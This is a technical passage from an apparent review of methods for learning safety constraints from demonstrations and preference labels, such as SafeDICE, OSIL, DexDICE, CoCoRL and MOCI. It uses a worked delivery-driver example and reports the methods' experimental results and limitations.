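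Widening the dead zone lowered the cost on Goal from 28.1 with no dead zone to 27.5 at a width of 0.1, 18.5 at 1 and 16.5 at 2. The width of 2 also reduced the return to 22.5. Li and colleagues compared these settings by how closely the fitted costs matched the distribution of true costs, which a firm would not know. In normal use, PbCRL adjusts δ while the policy trains so that the share of trajectories it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that raters mark as unsafe. This needs fresh labels, but far fewer than the initial fit.

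The labels in these tests were perfect because a program answered the 20,000 queries using the true cost. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency. Real labels would contain mistakes, and the dead zone would make some of them worse, because a safe trajectory mislabeled as unsafe gets the same extra push as a real violation.

### A few known violations and a large archive

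A delivery firm is unlikely to have 20,000 comparisons, but it may well have incident reports and an archive of unchecked trips. Three methods learn from this kind of data without knowing the reward or the cost. All three train a policy to copy the archive while avoiding whatever distinguishes the known violations.

The earliest is SafeDICE, by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*. It treats the archive as a mixture in which a share α of the state-action pairs comes from violating behaviour and the rest from safe behaviour. The formula that Burnwal and colleagues give for the method is equivalent to

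ρ_safe = (ρ_archive − α ρ_violating) / (1 − α),

where each ρ is an occupancy measure. Suppose turning into the school street makes up 10% of the archive and 18% of the known violations, and half the archive is violating behaviour. Safe drivers then account for (0.10 − 0.09) / 0.5 = 2%. In practice, a classifier that separates known violations from the archive supplies the ratio between the measures. SafeDICE then turns the estimate into a weight for each recorded action and trains a policy to copy the actions in proportion to those weights.

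The subtraction works only if the violations in the archive resemble the labelled ones. Burnwal and colleagues object that real trips do not divide neatly into safe and unsafe, because many fall somewhere in between. The result also depends on α, and such shares are known to be hard to estimate.

SafeMIL, the method with batches of trajectories described earlier, handles the unknown contents of the archive differently. An archive trip may itself be a violation, so it would be wrong to assume that any single one is safer than a labelled violation. SafeMIL therefore compares batches of K trips and trains the cost function to give the batch of known violations the higher average cost. If a share q of the archive is safe, a batch drawn from it contains at least one safe trip with probability

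1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

With q at 5%, this probability is 34% for batches of 8 and 99.9% for batches of 128, the size used in the main experiments. If all violations cost about the same, one safe trip brings the batch's true average cost below that of the known violations. Larger batches made the policy safer for a simulated swimming robot, but on Goal, batches of 1 and 8 did slightly better than larger ones, which does not follow from the argument.

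Burnwal and colleagues compared SafeMIL with several rivals, including SafeDICE and an adaptation of T-REX that ranks every archive trajectory above every known violation. The figures are the cost per episode above that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs:

| Task | Plain copying | SafeDICE | T-REX adaptation | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
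| Swimming robot, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circling inside boundaries | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was far safer under speed limits, but the simple ranking did much better on the circling task. The numbers for Button are negative because every method had a lower cost there than the reference policy. SafeDICE was hardly better than plain copying on most tasks. Trajectories of intermediate cost cannot explain this, because the archive contained only the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the original data. However, a competitor ran these experiments, and SafeDICE might do better with other settings.

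OSIL, the later method by the same researchers, allows any mixture of costs in the archive. It compares single trajectories, on the reasoning that archive trips cost less on average even if some comparisons are wrong. A further term in the loss gives similar internal representations to steps from the same short stretch of a trajectory, and removing this term made the policies less safe on five of six tasks. The policy then minimises

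−(average of log π(a | s) over the archive) + λ × (expected future cost under π).

The logarithmic term trains the policy π to copy the archive. The other term penalises π for the cost that the learned function predicts for its actions, and λ increases when the function predicts a higher cost for those actions than for the recorded ones. SafeMIL, by contrast, can only give recorded trips more or less weight.

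Averaged over six tasks, the best rival method incurred nearly 2.8 times as much cost as OSIL. On the circling task, OSIL's results gradually worsened as Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of known violations from 50 to 5, but it still outperformed the other methods. When they replaced the learned cost with the true one, results barely changed on the tasks with speed limits. On Goal and Button, the learned cost produced cautious policies that earned less reward than policies trained on the true cost, which suggests that the learned cost discouraged some harmless behaviour.

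These methods give the firm a driving policy, but not a rule it could write down. SafeDICE produces a policy directly. SafeMIL and OSIL learn cost functions that estimate how likely each step is to belong to a violation, but they don't infer how much of that cost is acceptable. A lorry with different brakes would need a new policy, and only the learned cost function might be reusable.

### Separate examples of safety and speed

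A firm may also have some drivers known to be careful and others known to be fast. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, argue that demonstrations with both qualities are hard to obtain, and that merely pooling careful and fast experts leaves the learner with the problem of disentangling the two. Their method, DexDICE, keeps the sets apart. It uses safe demonstrations that may be slow, fast demonstrations that may be unsafe, and a larger unlabelled set. It looks for the occupancy measure ρ that minimises

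KL(ρ ‖ ρ_fast), subject to ρ(s, a) = 0 wherever ρ_safe(s, a) = 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent should drive as much like the fast drivers as possible while doing only what a careful driver has done. Suppose the careful drivers take the country road on 95% of trips and the ring road on 5%, while the fast drivers take the school street on 60% and the ring road on 40%. DexDICE would take the ring road every time. A method that stayed close to how often the careful drivers use each road would take the slow country road on many trips.

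With continuous states, no two actions are exactly alike, so DexDICE has to estimate which ones are safe. It trains a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from the unlabelled data, sets a threshold that rejects about 1% of the steps in the safe demonstrations, and forbids any action that scores below it. Seo and colleagues prove that, with an accurate enough classifier and a suitable threshold, the ideal policy has a high probability of staying out of the unsafe region. The guarantee does not cover the policy they train, because that policy gives every action at least a tiny probability.

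DexDICE received 10 safe and 10 fast demonstrations for each of 38 simulated tasks. It kept to the cost limit on 31 tasks and had the highest return of any safe method on 19. A variant that matched the frequencies in the safe demonstrations kept to the limit on 32 tasks, but its average return was lower in all three groups of tasks (in one group, a normalised return of 0.46 compared with 0.59). Simply copying the fast demonstrations broke the limit on 33 tasks. In separate tests on six tasks, DexDICE performed poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations, or when 5% or less of the fast set was also safe. In the latter case, the two sets hardly overlap, so the safe demonstrations contain little of the fast behaviour that would be allowed.

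Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a real wheeled robot that had to get past two obstacles. One operator steered it with a joystick for 114 runs, including 10 deliberately aggressive and 10 deliberately cautious ones. DexDICE reached the goal in all 10 trials and never came too close to an obstacle. Imitating only the cautious runs succeeded in 8 trials and took 36.0 seconds on average, compared with 16.9 for DexDICE. The operator had the same idea of what was unsafe in the aggressive and cautious runs, so the experiment did not involve conflicting rules.

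If the demonstrators' rules conflict, the safe set would behave like a pooled list of bans, and one careful car driver using the school street could make it count as safe for lorries too. Soft constraints are also a problem, because DexDICE restricts which actions the policy may take but not how often it takes them. A careful driver who is allowed 2.5 minutes above the speed limit sometimes speeds legitimately. Those moments would put speeding among the safe actions, and the policy could then speed as often as the fast drivers do.

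### What raters judge, and by whose rule

The results so far depend on labels that concern safety and follow one rule. Real raters may consider other things, and they may have different rules in mind. Suppose Eva supervises heavy lorries, which may not use the school street, and Finn supervises vans carrying fuel, which may not use the tunnel on the ring road. The firm shows them the same three trips. It first asks which trips were better overall and then which ones were unsafe:

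| Trip | Minutes | Eva's overall order | Finn's overall order | Unsafe for Eva | Unsafe for Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ring road | 12 | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| B: school street | 10 | 3 | 1 | yes | no |
| C: ring road after wrong turnings | 16 | 2 | 3 | no | yes |

Eva's overall order mixes skill with safety. She puts C above B because of the ban, but she puts A above C only because the driver of C got lost. If a learner treats the whole order as an order of costs, as PbCRL would, it must give C a higher cost than A. Both trips used the ring road, so the learner assigns the extra cost to the trainee's wrong turnings and wrongly infers a rule against them. PBICRL avoids this error here because the known reward already accounts for the four extra minutes. But if Eva had also marked C down for harsh braking, which the reward leaves out, PBICRL could wrongly infer a constraint against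 that too.

If the firm asks only about safety, Eva rates A and C the same, so the labels no longer reflect the trainee's mistake. The formula must then change too, because PBICRL assumes that a rater weighs the penalty against the reward. Given the answer that C is safer than B, it would infer a penalty of more than about six minutes, even though Eva wasn't considering time.

Asking people about helpfulness and harmlessness separately is practical, and an existing dataset contains such judgments of chatbot answers. Li and colleagues used it to train a small language model, fitting the reward to the helpfulness labels and the cost to the harmlessness labels. As judged by another language model, PbCRL had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for a method with the ordinary Bradley–Terry cost. This was their only experiment with human labels.

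Even accurate safety labels may correlate with skill in the data. In SafeMIL's experiments, as in OSIL's, the violating trajectories had a higher average return than the safe ones on all six tasks. On the four-legged robot, for instance, the averages were 2,865 and 1,865. A cost function can therefore separate the two sets partly by assigning high costs to successful behaviour. Adding slow trips to the violations doesn't solve this, since OSIL and the methods it was compared with all failed when the labelled set contained both.

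The disagreement between Eva and Finn is harder to deal with. Each of them is perfectly consistent, but they give opposite answers whenever B is compared with another trip. Suppose PBICRL fits one set of penalties to both overall orders, with a β of 1, no margins and total minutes as the reward. Only the difference x between the penalties for the school street and the tunnel affects the order. Eva's ranking of A above B suggests that x is more than 2, and her ranking of C above B that it is more than 6. Finn's answers suggest the opposite in both cases. The likelihood is highest halfway between, at

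x = (2 + 6) / 2 = 4.

The simplest way to produce this difference is a four-minute penalty on the school street and none on the tunnel. Fuel vans would then go through the tunnel on an ordinary day, and lorries would drive past the school whenever the ring road was more than four minutes slower. The size of the penalty depends on how long the lost trainee took, and has nothing to do with either rule. If the trainee had taken 20 minutes instead of 16, x would have been 6.

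Asking only about safety makes the contradiction clearer but doesn't resolve it. Eva's and Finn's answers cancel exactly, so the pooled fit assigns the two routes equal cost. With 70 supervisors like Eva and 30 like Finn, it would assign the school street a higher cost and rank the tunnel as safer, so the majority's rule would win, as it does under the Borda count. More answers from the same people would only make the learner more certain of this result.

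Finn's answer to the safety question at least shows that he has a rule. His overall ranking, B then A then C, is the order of the trips by time, and a supervisor of cars with no restrictions would have given the same one. If Eva and Finn had both applied the ban on the school street and differed only in how much they valued speed, they would both have ranked B last as long as the ban mattered more to them than the time saved.

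## Recovering a constraint shared by demonstrators with different goals

Eva and Finn contradict each other only because they apply different rules. People who apply the same rule can want very different things without contradicting each other, and their differences can even help a learner. Drivers with different destinations or tastes together use more of the map, so the learner sees more of what the rule allows.

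### Wider coverage and fewer false bans

A road that is closed to everyone looks the same in recordings as a road that nobody needed. Suppose the ban on the school street applies to all of a firm's drivers, and the firm records 20 trips by drivers who only want to save time. Under the maximum-entropy model, each driver takes the country road with a probability of 4.7%, so there is a 38% chance that it never appears in the recordings and nothing contradicts a ban on it. Now suppose that ten of the 20 trips come from drivers for whom the scenery on the country road is worth four minutes of travel time. These drivers take it 73% of the time, and the chance that it never appears falls to about one in 800,000.

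In general, if group k makes nₖ trips and uses an allowed road with probability pₖ on each trip, the chance that the road never appears is the product of (1 − pₖ)^nₖ over all groups. A single group that uses the road often makes this product tiny. Recording more drivers who rarely use it helps much less. With 40 trips by drivers who only want to save time, there would still be a 14% chance that the country road never appears.

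Varied goals can also make some demonstrations less informative. A driver who likes the scenery would save only one minute by taking the school street instead of the country road, so avoiding the school street is weaker evidence of a ban. Each such trip favours a ban by a factor of about 3, compared with 8 for a driver who wants to save time. The learner must also take the goals into account. If it assumed that everyone wanted to save time, it would also have to infer a ban on the ring road to explain a trip on the country road. Researchers have handled this by supplying each demonstrator's reward, estimating it, or finding an argument that does not depend on it.

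### One constraint for many tasks

In their 2023 work on shared safety constraints, Kim and colleagues assume that each task has its own known reward, while the dynamics and the constraint are the same for all tasks. A kitchen robot, for example, should not break plates whatever job it is doing. They set up the search for the constraint as a game. For each task, one player looks for the policy that earns the most within the current constraint. A single opponent then looks for the cost function c that maximises

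Σₖ [ C(learner's policy for task k) − C(expert's policy for task k) ],

where C is the expected cumulative cost under c. The opponent thus puts costs on whatever the learners do more often than the experts, and it may choose only constraints that the experts on all the tasks obey. The two sides take turns, and at the end the researchers keep the constraint that does best on held-out data.

With only one task, this game leads to false bans. Most training methods make a policy slightly random, so it occasionally visits every place it can reach. The opponent then gains by forbidding every place the expert did not visit, including safe ones.

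The program that Kim and colleagues ran shows how data from other tasks correct this. It trains a neural network by least squares to output 1 on the learners' steps and −1 on the experts'. If the learners visit a place with total frequency L and the experts with total frequency E, the best-fitting output is

(L − E) / (L + E).

Suppose the recordings of drivers who want to save time happen not to include the country road. The learner still takes it on 4.7% of trips, so L is 0.047, E is 0 and the network outputs 1, which marks the road as forbidden. If the same network is also trained on drivers who like the scenery, where learner and expert both take the road on 73% of trips, the output falls to 0.03. Fitting a separate network to each group and combining the outputs afterwards would not work, because the first would output 1 and the second 0, giving an average of 0.5 and a maximum of 1.

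Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. The ten tasks had different goals on the right-hand side of the maze. A network trained on one task marked false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks, or taking their maximum, also gave a poor map. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered the walls approximately. After one round of the game, the learned policies matched the experts' reward and violations on average. A planner set waypoints on a 10-by-10 grid and ready-made controllers moved the robot between them, which made the control problem easier.

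Repeating the rounds helps most clearly in their single-task experiments, where the robot had to obey a speed limit or stay on one side of a line. After ten rounds, the error in the fitted limit was 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for position. Their version of the earlier method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, which fits the constraint only once, had errors of 0.246 for speed and 0.311 for position. On the speed task, their own method had an error of 0.249 after its first round, so its advantage there comes from the repetition. Their version of the earlier method also samples trajectories differently, because the original sampling is impractical for trajectories of 1,000 steps.

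Kim and colleagues' condition for recovering the true cost everywhere calls for as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be optimal and use the whole budget, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Even then, comparing the experts cannot reveal a change that adds the same amount to every policy's total cost, such as a constant added to every state-action pair, although Kim and colleagues state in a lemma that the solution is unique up to scale. This ambiguity is harmless if the budget changes by the same amount as the total cost.

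They also prove a weaker guarantee for tasks drawn at random from some population. With enough tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that, on average over new tasks, are nearly as safe as the experts and earn nearly as much reward. With 1,000 candidate constraints, an error of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 2,100 tasks even on the most favourable reading, while the maze had only ten. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the policy could still be dangerous on a few tasks.

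### Mixtures of safe policies

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a shared constraint cannot always be replaced by a single penalty added to every demonstrator's reward, which would be simpler. Suppose two roads lead to a customer, and drivers may use each road for at most half of their trips, so they must split their trips equally. An equal split is optimal for a driver with no preference only if the penalties on the two roads are equal, but for a driver who prefers one road by a minute, it is optimal only if the penalty on that road is a minute larger. No single pair of penalties meets both conditions. Kim and colleagues point out that this result does not apply to their method, because the method scales the learned cost separately for each task.

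Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem by not estimating rewards at all. Their method, CoCoRL, assumes that all demonstrators are safe and have the same cost functions and the same budgets. It then uses the fact that expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure. Let two demonstrators have expected costs C₁ and C₂, both within a budget ε. Before each trip, a third driver tosses a weighted coin, following the first demonstrator's policy with probability λ and the second's otherwise. The third driver's occupancy measure is λρ₁ + (1 − λ)ρ₂, so the expected cost is

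λC₁ + (1 − λ)C₂ ≤ λε + (1 − λ)ε = ε.

The mixture is therefore safe too. The argument extends to any number of demonstrators and costs. Because it does not involve rewards, the demonstrators can even be bad at their tasks, as long as they are safe.

CoCoRL treats each demonstrator's average behaviour as a point and takes the convex hull, the set of all mixtures of those points. Each flat face of the hull gives a linear inequality, which can serve as a cost function with a budget. An ordinary constrained learner can then search the hull for the policy with the highest return under a new reward. When states are continuous, the points are average features, such as speed or distance to other cars, and the method assumes every cost is a weighted sum of those features.

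This guarantee requires a conservative estimate of what is permitted, which can exclude the best permissible policy. Suppose all drivers may use the school street on up to 20% of trips. One driver wants to save time and takes the school street on 20% of trips and the ring road on 80%. Another always takes the ring road because of the filling station, and a third always takes the country road for the scenery. The authorities then introduce a toll on the ring road, which a new driver counts as ten extra minutes. The best permissible policy is to use the school street on 20% of trips and the country road on the rest, which takes 14 minutes on average. But in the hull of the three recorded policies, every trip past the school comes with at least four trips on the ring road. The best policy in the hull is therefore to take the country road every day, which takes 15 minutes.

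Lindner and colleagues prove that no method can safely allow policies outside the hull without further assumptions, because for any such policy one can construct costs and rewards that make all the demonstrators optimal and that policy unsafe. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to replaying earlier behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Both points are correct. To allow policies outside the hull, Kim and colleagues use the known rewards and a restricted set of candidate constraints. If either is wrong, their method can allow an unsafe policy.

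Varied goals are even more important for CoCoRL because it treats everything outside the hull as forbidden. If each demonstrator is optimal for a linear reward drawn at random, the hull eventually includes the best safe policy for any new reward from the same distribution. The bound on how many demonstrated policies this takes depends on the number of corners of the true safe set. With ten corners, about 460 policies are enough to reduce the chance of missing the best safe policy to 10%. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features.

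In 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain squares, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies over 100 random runs, while methods that estimated a reward and added it to the new task's reward did not. Choosing the best demonstrated policy worked exactly as well as CoCoRL until Lindner and colleagues changed the dynamics, which made the copied policies unsafe.

The driving test used a simulated four-way junction with limits on speed and on the distance to other cars. Computer-generated drivers demonstrated left and right turns, and the learner then had to go straight. In another version, the learner trained among defensive drivers and was tested among aggressive ones. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe in both versions and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. The methods based on estimated rewards usually avoided crashes, which also lowered the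 reward, but they ignored rules that conflicted with the task, such as the speed limit. Part of CoCoRL's safety record came from a fallback controller. When the hull was small, the program sometimes found no policy inside it and used this controller, which stops before the junction and stays there, so it is safe but never completes a trip. All the policies that the program did find in the hull were also safe.

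### Estimating the goals and the bans together

CoCoRL can ignore the demonstrators' goals, but it cannot be used to infer why they avoided something. MOCI, by Shah and colleagues, estimates the goals and a set of hard constraints together. It assumes K types of demonstrator, each with its own weights on features of the environment, and one set C of forbidden states that everyone avoids. The trajectories are not labelled by type.

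MOCI uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for data with missing labels. It alternates between guessing the labels and refitting the model. Let qₖ be the current estimate of the share of trajectories that come from type k, and wₖ the weights of that type. The expectation step computes the probability that trajectory i came from type k:

hᵢₖ = qₖ P(trajectoryᵢ | C, wₖ) / Σⱼ qⱼ P(trajectoryᵢ | C, wⱼ).

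The maximisation step has three parts. It first sets each share qₖ to the average of hᵢₖ over all trajectories. It then adjusts the weights of each type in the direction

Σᵢ hᵢₖ (features of trajectory i − average features the model predicts for type k),

so a trajectory affects a type's weights only as far as it probably belongs to that type. Finally, it runs Scobee and Sastry's greedy search over the states that no demonstrator visited, judging each candidate ban by how much it raises the likelihood of all the trajectories under the whole mixture. The procedure then returns to the expectation step.

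MOCI's guesses about goals and bans affect each other. Suppose half the drivers want only to save time, and the other half also value the filling station on the ring road at three minutes. While MOCI assumes every street is open, it would attribute a trip on the ring road to the second type with a probability of 86%. Once it infers that the school street is banned, it expects both types to take the ring road on nearly every trip, so the probability falls to 51% and the trip is almost no evidence of the driver's type.

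Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with four kinds of terrain. One expert preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. Both started in the top left corner and ended in the bottom right. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, ten by each expert, MOCI recovered the two preferences and the ban on water tiles. It also inferred bans on some harmless tiles that neither expert had visited. These false bans became rarer as the number of trajectories rose from one, and slightly more common when the grid grew and the number of trajectories stayed at 20. Because water was also one of the terrain features, MOCI could explain the experts' avoidance of it as a dislike or as a ban, and it inferred both a dislike and a ban for each expert.

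The headline comparison looks decisive. On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the likelihood method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the permissibility network from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If each tile counts as either allowed or forbidden, the older methods got the equivalent of six and nine tiles wrong out of 25, while MOCI got less than one wrong. It seems natural to credit the mixture of types, but a further experiment makes that doubtful. Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with one type and with two on the same trajectories, using 50 random datasets:

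| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of true bans found | 0.935 | 0.955 |
| Share of allowed tiles wrongly banned | 0.0219 | 0.0206 |
| F1 score (combines missed and false bans) | 0.891 | 0.907 |

With a single type, and so no mixture, the error was already about the same as the headline figure. The comparison is only approximate because the two experiments appear to use different grids. No whole number of wrong tiles in 50 runs on a 5-by-5 grid would produce the errors in this table, but every figure exactly fits a 6-by-6 grid with four forbidden tiles. On that grid, the one-type version would have made 48 mistakes on 1,800 tiles, and the two-type version 42.

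A difference of six tiles is small, and the F1 scores varied by more than 0.12 between datasets. The second type improved the fit only slightly, making each trajectory about 3% more probable. The mixture therefore explains little of the tenfold gain over the older methods. The gain more likely comes from learning the reward from the trajectories, which even the one-type version does. The older methods take the reward as given and can go wrong if it doesn't suit the demonstrators. The mixture might contribute more when demonstrators' goals differ more than those of two walkers with the same start and finish. MOCI requires the number of types to be set in advance, and it cannot learn soft constraints.

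### Agreement on safety in pooled preferences

The same idea applies to comparisons. Lin and Brown showed that pooling users' comparisons preserves their agreement on safety if they all give unsafe actions the same large penalty, K. Their first theorem requires K to exceed 2LM, where L is the number of steps in each trajectory and M is the largest personal reward or penalty for a single step. This is the most that two trajectories can differ in how well they serve a user's goal. Every user then prefers a safe trajectory to an unsafe one, and the safe trajectory does at least as well as the unsafe one against any third trajectory. It therefore has the higher Borda count and the higher pooled utility.

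The experiments did not meet this condition. Lin and Brown set K to 10 because larger penalties made it hard for the agents to explore. On their navigation task, users compared 16-step segments, and each step could earn a personal reward of up to 1. A user could therefore still prefer a segment with a violation if it served their goal much better. Even so, the pooled utility was higher for safe trajectories than for unsafe ones in the two tasks where they examined it.

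Their second theorem concerns the goals. Suppose there are n trajectories, and consider all the pairs on which users disagree. Let N be the smallest number of trajectories that the largest group ranks between the two members of such a pair. If that group supplies a share of the comparisons greater than

(n − 1) / (N + n),

the pooled utility ranks all trajectories exactly as that group does. With ten trajectories and N equal to 0, the threshold is 90%. This is a worst case. If two groups agree on safety but rank everything else in opposite orders, a tighter version of the theorem puts the threshold at one half. The pooled utility is then safe, but it represents only the majority's goal. An agent that adds it to the reward for a new task will be drawn towards that goal even when the new task requires something else.

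Lin and Brown therefore combine policies instead of rewards. Their method needs sets of comparisons, each known to come from a single user, but not the user's identity. A neural network summarises each set as a few numbers that represent the user's goal. For each summary, a second network learns a skill, which is a policy that does what a user with that goal would prefer. For a new task, a high-level policy chooses which skill to follow at each step and maximises only the new task's reward. If every skill is perfectly safe, so is any sequence of them. If the skills are imperfect, the expected number of violations is at most mδ/K, where m is the number of skills used in a trajectory, δ is the largest amount by which a skill falls short of its best possible utility, and K is the penalty for a violation. For example, if m = 100, δ = 0.5 and K = 10, the bound is 5 violations.

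Lin and Brown tested this on six simulated control tasks. In the navigation task, for example, users wanted to reach one of the four corners of a map, and the new tasks had goals elsewhere on the map. The table gives averages over the six tasks, scaled so that an agent trained with the true safety rule has a reward of 1 and an agent trained on the new reward alone has a cost of 1.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
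|---|---|---|
| New reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| True safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Utility from labels about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| New reward and pooled utility, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned through a fitted reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills learned directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Using the skills reduced the reward by 7% or 8% and removed almost all of the cost. Most of the remaining cost came from the navigation task, where it was 0.166 for one version and 0.069 for the other, compared with 0.038 for the agent trained with the true rule. Separate safety labels worked slightly better than either version, so a firm that can ask people about safety alone has less need for this method.

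In another test, one goal supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. When the pooled utility was added to the new reward, the average reward over ten weightings fell from 1.07 to 0.93, and the average cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. When the pooled utility had most of the weight, the agent was safe but did well only on tasks similar to the majority's. The two skill-based versions lost at most 0.02 in reward, and their average costs stayed at or below 0.04, but on a simulated running robot, the cost of the version trained directly on comparisons rose from 0.026 to 0.136.

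The language test was much smaller. Its only prompt was a request to talk about a pet, and the possible answers were about birds, dogs or cats, some with a harmful sentence added. One simulated user supplied 80% of the comparisons and a second supplied the rest. They ranked the animals in opposite orders, but both preferred any harmless answer to any harmful one. Lin and Brown then rewarded answers according to two new rankings of the animals, regardless of harm. An agent trained only on that reward scored 0.95 and chose a harmful answer 24% of the time. The skill-based agent scored 0.75 and never chose a harmful answer.

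The agent's lower score is about the highest that an agent that always avoids harm can get on this test. Half of the test pairs contained a harmful answer, and in about half of those the harmful answer was about the higher-ranked animal. Avoiding harm loses the point in those cases, which limits the score to roughly 0.75. However, the test only involved choosing between short answers about pets, which is far simpler than training a chatbot.

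A program generated all the preferences in these experiments from the true rewards. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, safety worsened while the task reward hardly changed. Safety also worsened when each user's set contained fewer comparisons. In a small set, a user may compare an unsafe trajectory only with worse ones, and the network can then learn to treat that trajectory as something the user wants. Lin and Brown acknowledge that a larger crowd is more likely to include people with different ideas of what is safe.

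### Shared costs but different limits

Demonstrators may agree on what counts as a cost but not on how much of it is acceptable. CoCoRL's proof then fails at its last step. If two demonstrators have budgets ε₁ and ε₂, the cost of a mixture is at most λε₁ + (1 − λ)ε₂, which can be as high as the larger budget. For the drivers who may spend 1 minute above the speed limit and those who may spend 6, the hull contains every average from 1 to 6 minutes. A learner rewarded for saving time will therefore choose 6, even if only one driver in the firm has the larger budget. When the cost functions also differ, as they do for heavy lorries and fuel vans, a mixture can break both groups' rules.

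The same mistake can occur when all drivers have the same budget, if the firm treats each trip as a separate demonstrator. A driver with an average budget of 2.5 minutes per trip can legitimately spend 6 minutes above the limit on some trips and 1 minute on others. If each trip is a separate point, the hull will allow 6 minutes on every trip. Each point must therefore be an average over many trips by one driver, so the firm needs to know who drove each trip.

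Lin and Brown reach a similar conclusion about crowds. If users share a cost function but tolerate different amounts of cost, the only limit they all agree on is the most permissive one. Combining skills can also exceed a budget that each skill meets on its own. Suppose a trip has two steps and a total budget of 1. One skill has a cost of 1 at the first step, and another has a cost of 1 at the second. An agent that follows the first skill and then switches to the second has a total cost of 2. With CoCoRL's mixtures, the agent avoids this by choosing one policy before the trip and keeping to it. Lin and Brown suggest following each skill for longer before switching, which makes the agent safer but less able to solve new tasks.

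*DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) tries to correct for experts' different attitudes to risk. From demonstrations of several tasks, the method learns a range of possible costs for each action instead of one number. It can then score an action by its average cost or by the average of its worst outcomes (conditional value at risk). If an action has a cost of 0 in eight cases out of ten and 5 in the other two, its average cost is 1, but the average over the worst fifth is 5. DIAL also trains a policy to explore as widely as possible within the learned risk limits, so that it has safe behaviour to start from on a new task. Yoo and Seo report fewer violations and more successes than earlier methods on control and navigation tasks. Someone still has to choose how cautious the agent should be on each new task. In the speeding example, the right choice depends on whether the new driver belongs to the group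 with 1 minute or the group with 6, and the range of costs does not include that information.

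## Grouping demonstrations by the constraint each demonstrator follows

A firm that knows which trips its lorries made and which its cars made can fit one constraint to each set. Many recordings lack such labels, or have labels that are incomplete or wrong. The learner must then sort the trajectories into demonstrator types, which are unobserved groups whose members share a rule, and infer each group's rule at the same time. The sorting is necessary because fitting all the trajectories together reproduces the overall frequencies but may not match any individual driver.

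### Sorting by goal and by style

Researchers first developed this kind of sorting for demonstrators with different goals. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, treat the trajectories as a mixture of K types, each with its own reward. They use expectation-maximisation, the procedure that Shah and colleagues later adapted for people who share one set of bans. If qₖ is the share of type k and πₖ is its current policy, a trajectory belongs to type k with a probability proportional to

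qₖ × Π πₖ(a | s),

where the product runs over all the steps in the trajectory.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave the program 12 trajectories from a 5-by-5 grid with puddles, where one demonstrator walked round the puddles and another ignored them. They allowed for five types, and the program found two distinct policies and three duplicates. One trajectory by the demonstrator who ignored puddles was ambiguous, and the program gave a probability of 0.3 that it came from the other demonstrator. The researchers also recorded a person imitating four kinds of driver in a simulator, from one who avoided collisions and stayed on the road to one who hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. Sorting these recordings gave a better policy for a new driver than pooling them or learning from the new driver's recording alone.

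Someone who walks round puddles may be obeying a rule, but this method can represent the rule only as a penalty in the reward. Yue and colleagues showed that such a penalty can fail to keep an agent safe in a new environment. The method also must compute each type's policy from a model of the environment, which is impractical for a real car.

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, removed the need for a model by extending the adversarial imitation method GAIL. Their policy receives a code c, drawn at random at the start of each trajectory and then kept fixed. Since the policy could simply ignore the code, a second network, Q, estimates the code from the policy's behaviour, and the policy earns a bonus when the estimate is right. The bonus raises a lower bound on the mutual information I, which measures how much the behaviour reveals about the code:

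E[log Q(c | trajectory)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; trajectory).

H(c) is the entropy of the code, a measure of how unpredictable it is. To save computation, Q takes a single state-action pair as input instead of a whole trajectory.

In one test, 80 recordings showed a car in a racing simulator overtaking another on either the left or the right. Without any labels, InfoGAIL classified 81.9% of the recorded state-action pairs correctly, compared with 50% for chance and 90.8% for an image classifier trained on labels. Plain GAIL, which has no mechanism for separating types, mixed the two behaviours. Its car passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead. Li, Song and Ermon explain that GAIL compares individual state-action pairs, so a policy can match most of them without producing any trajectory that a person would drive.

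InfoGAIL's latent code has a further weakness when researchers simulate a particular driver from a recording. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that a randomly drawn code may not match that driver's style, and proposes inferring the code from the first part of the recording instead.

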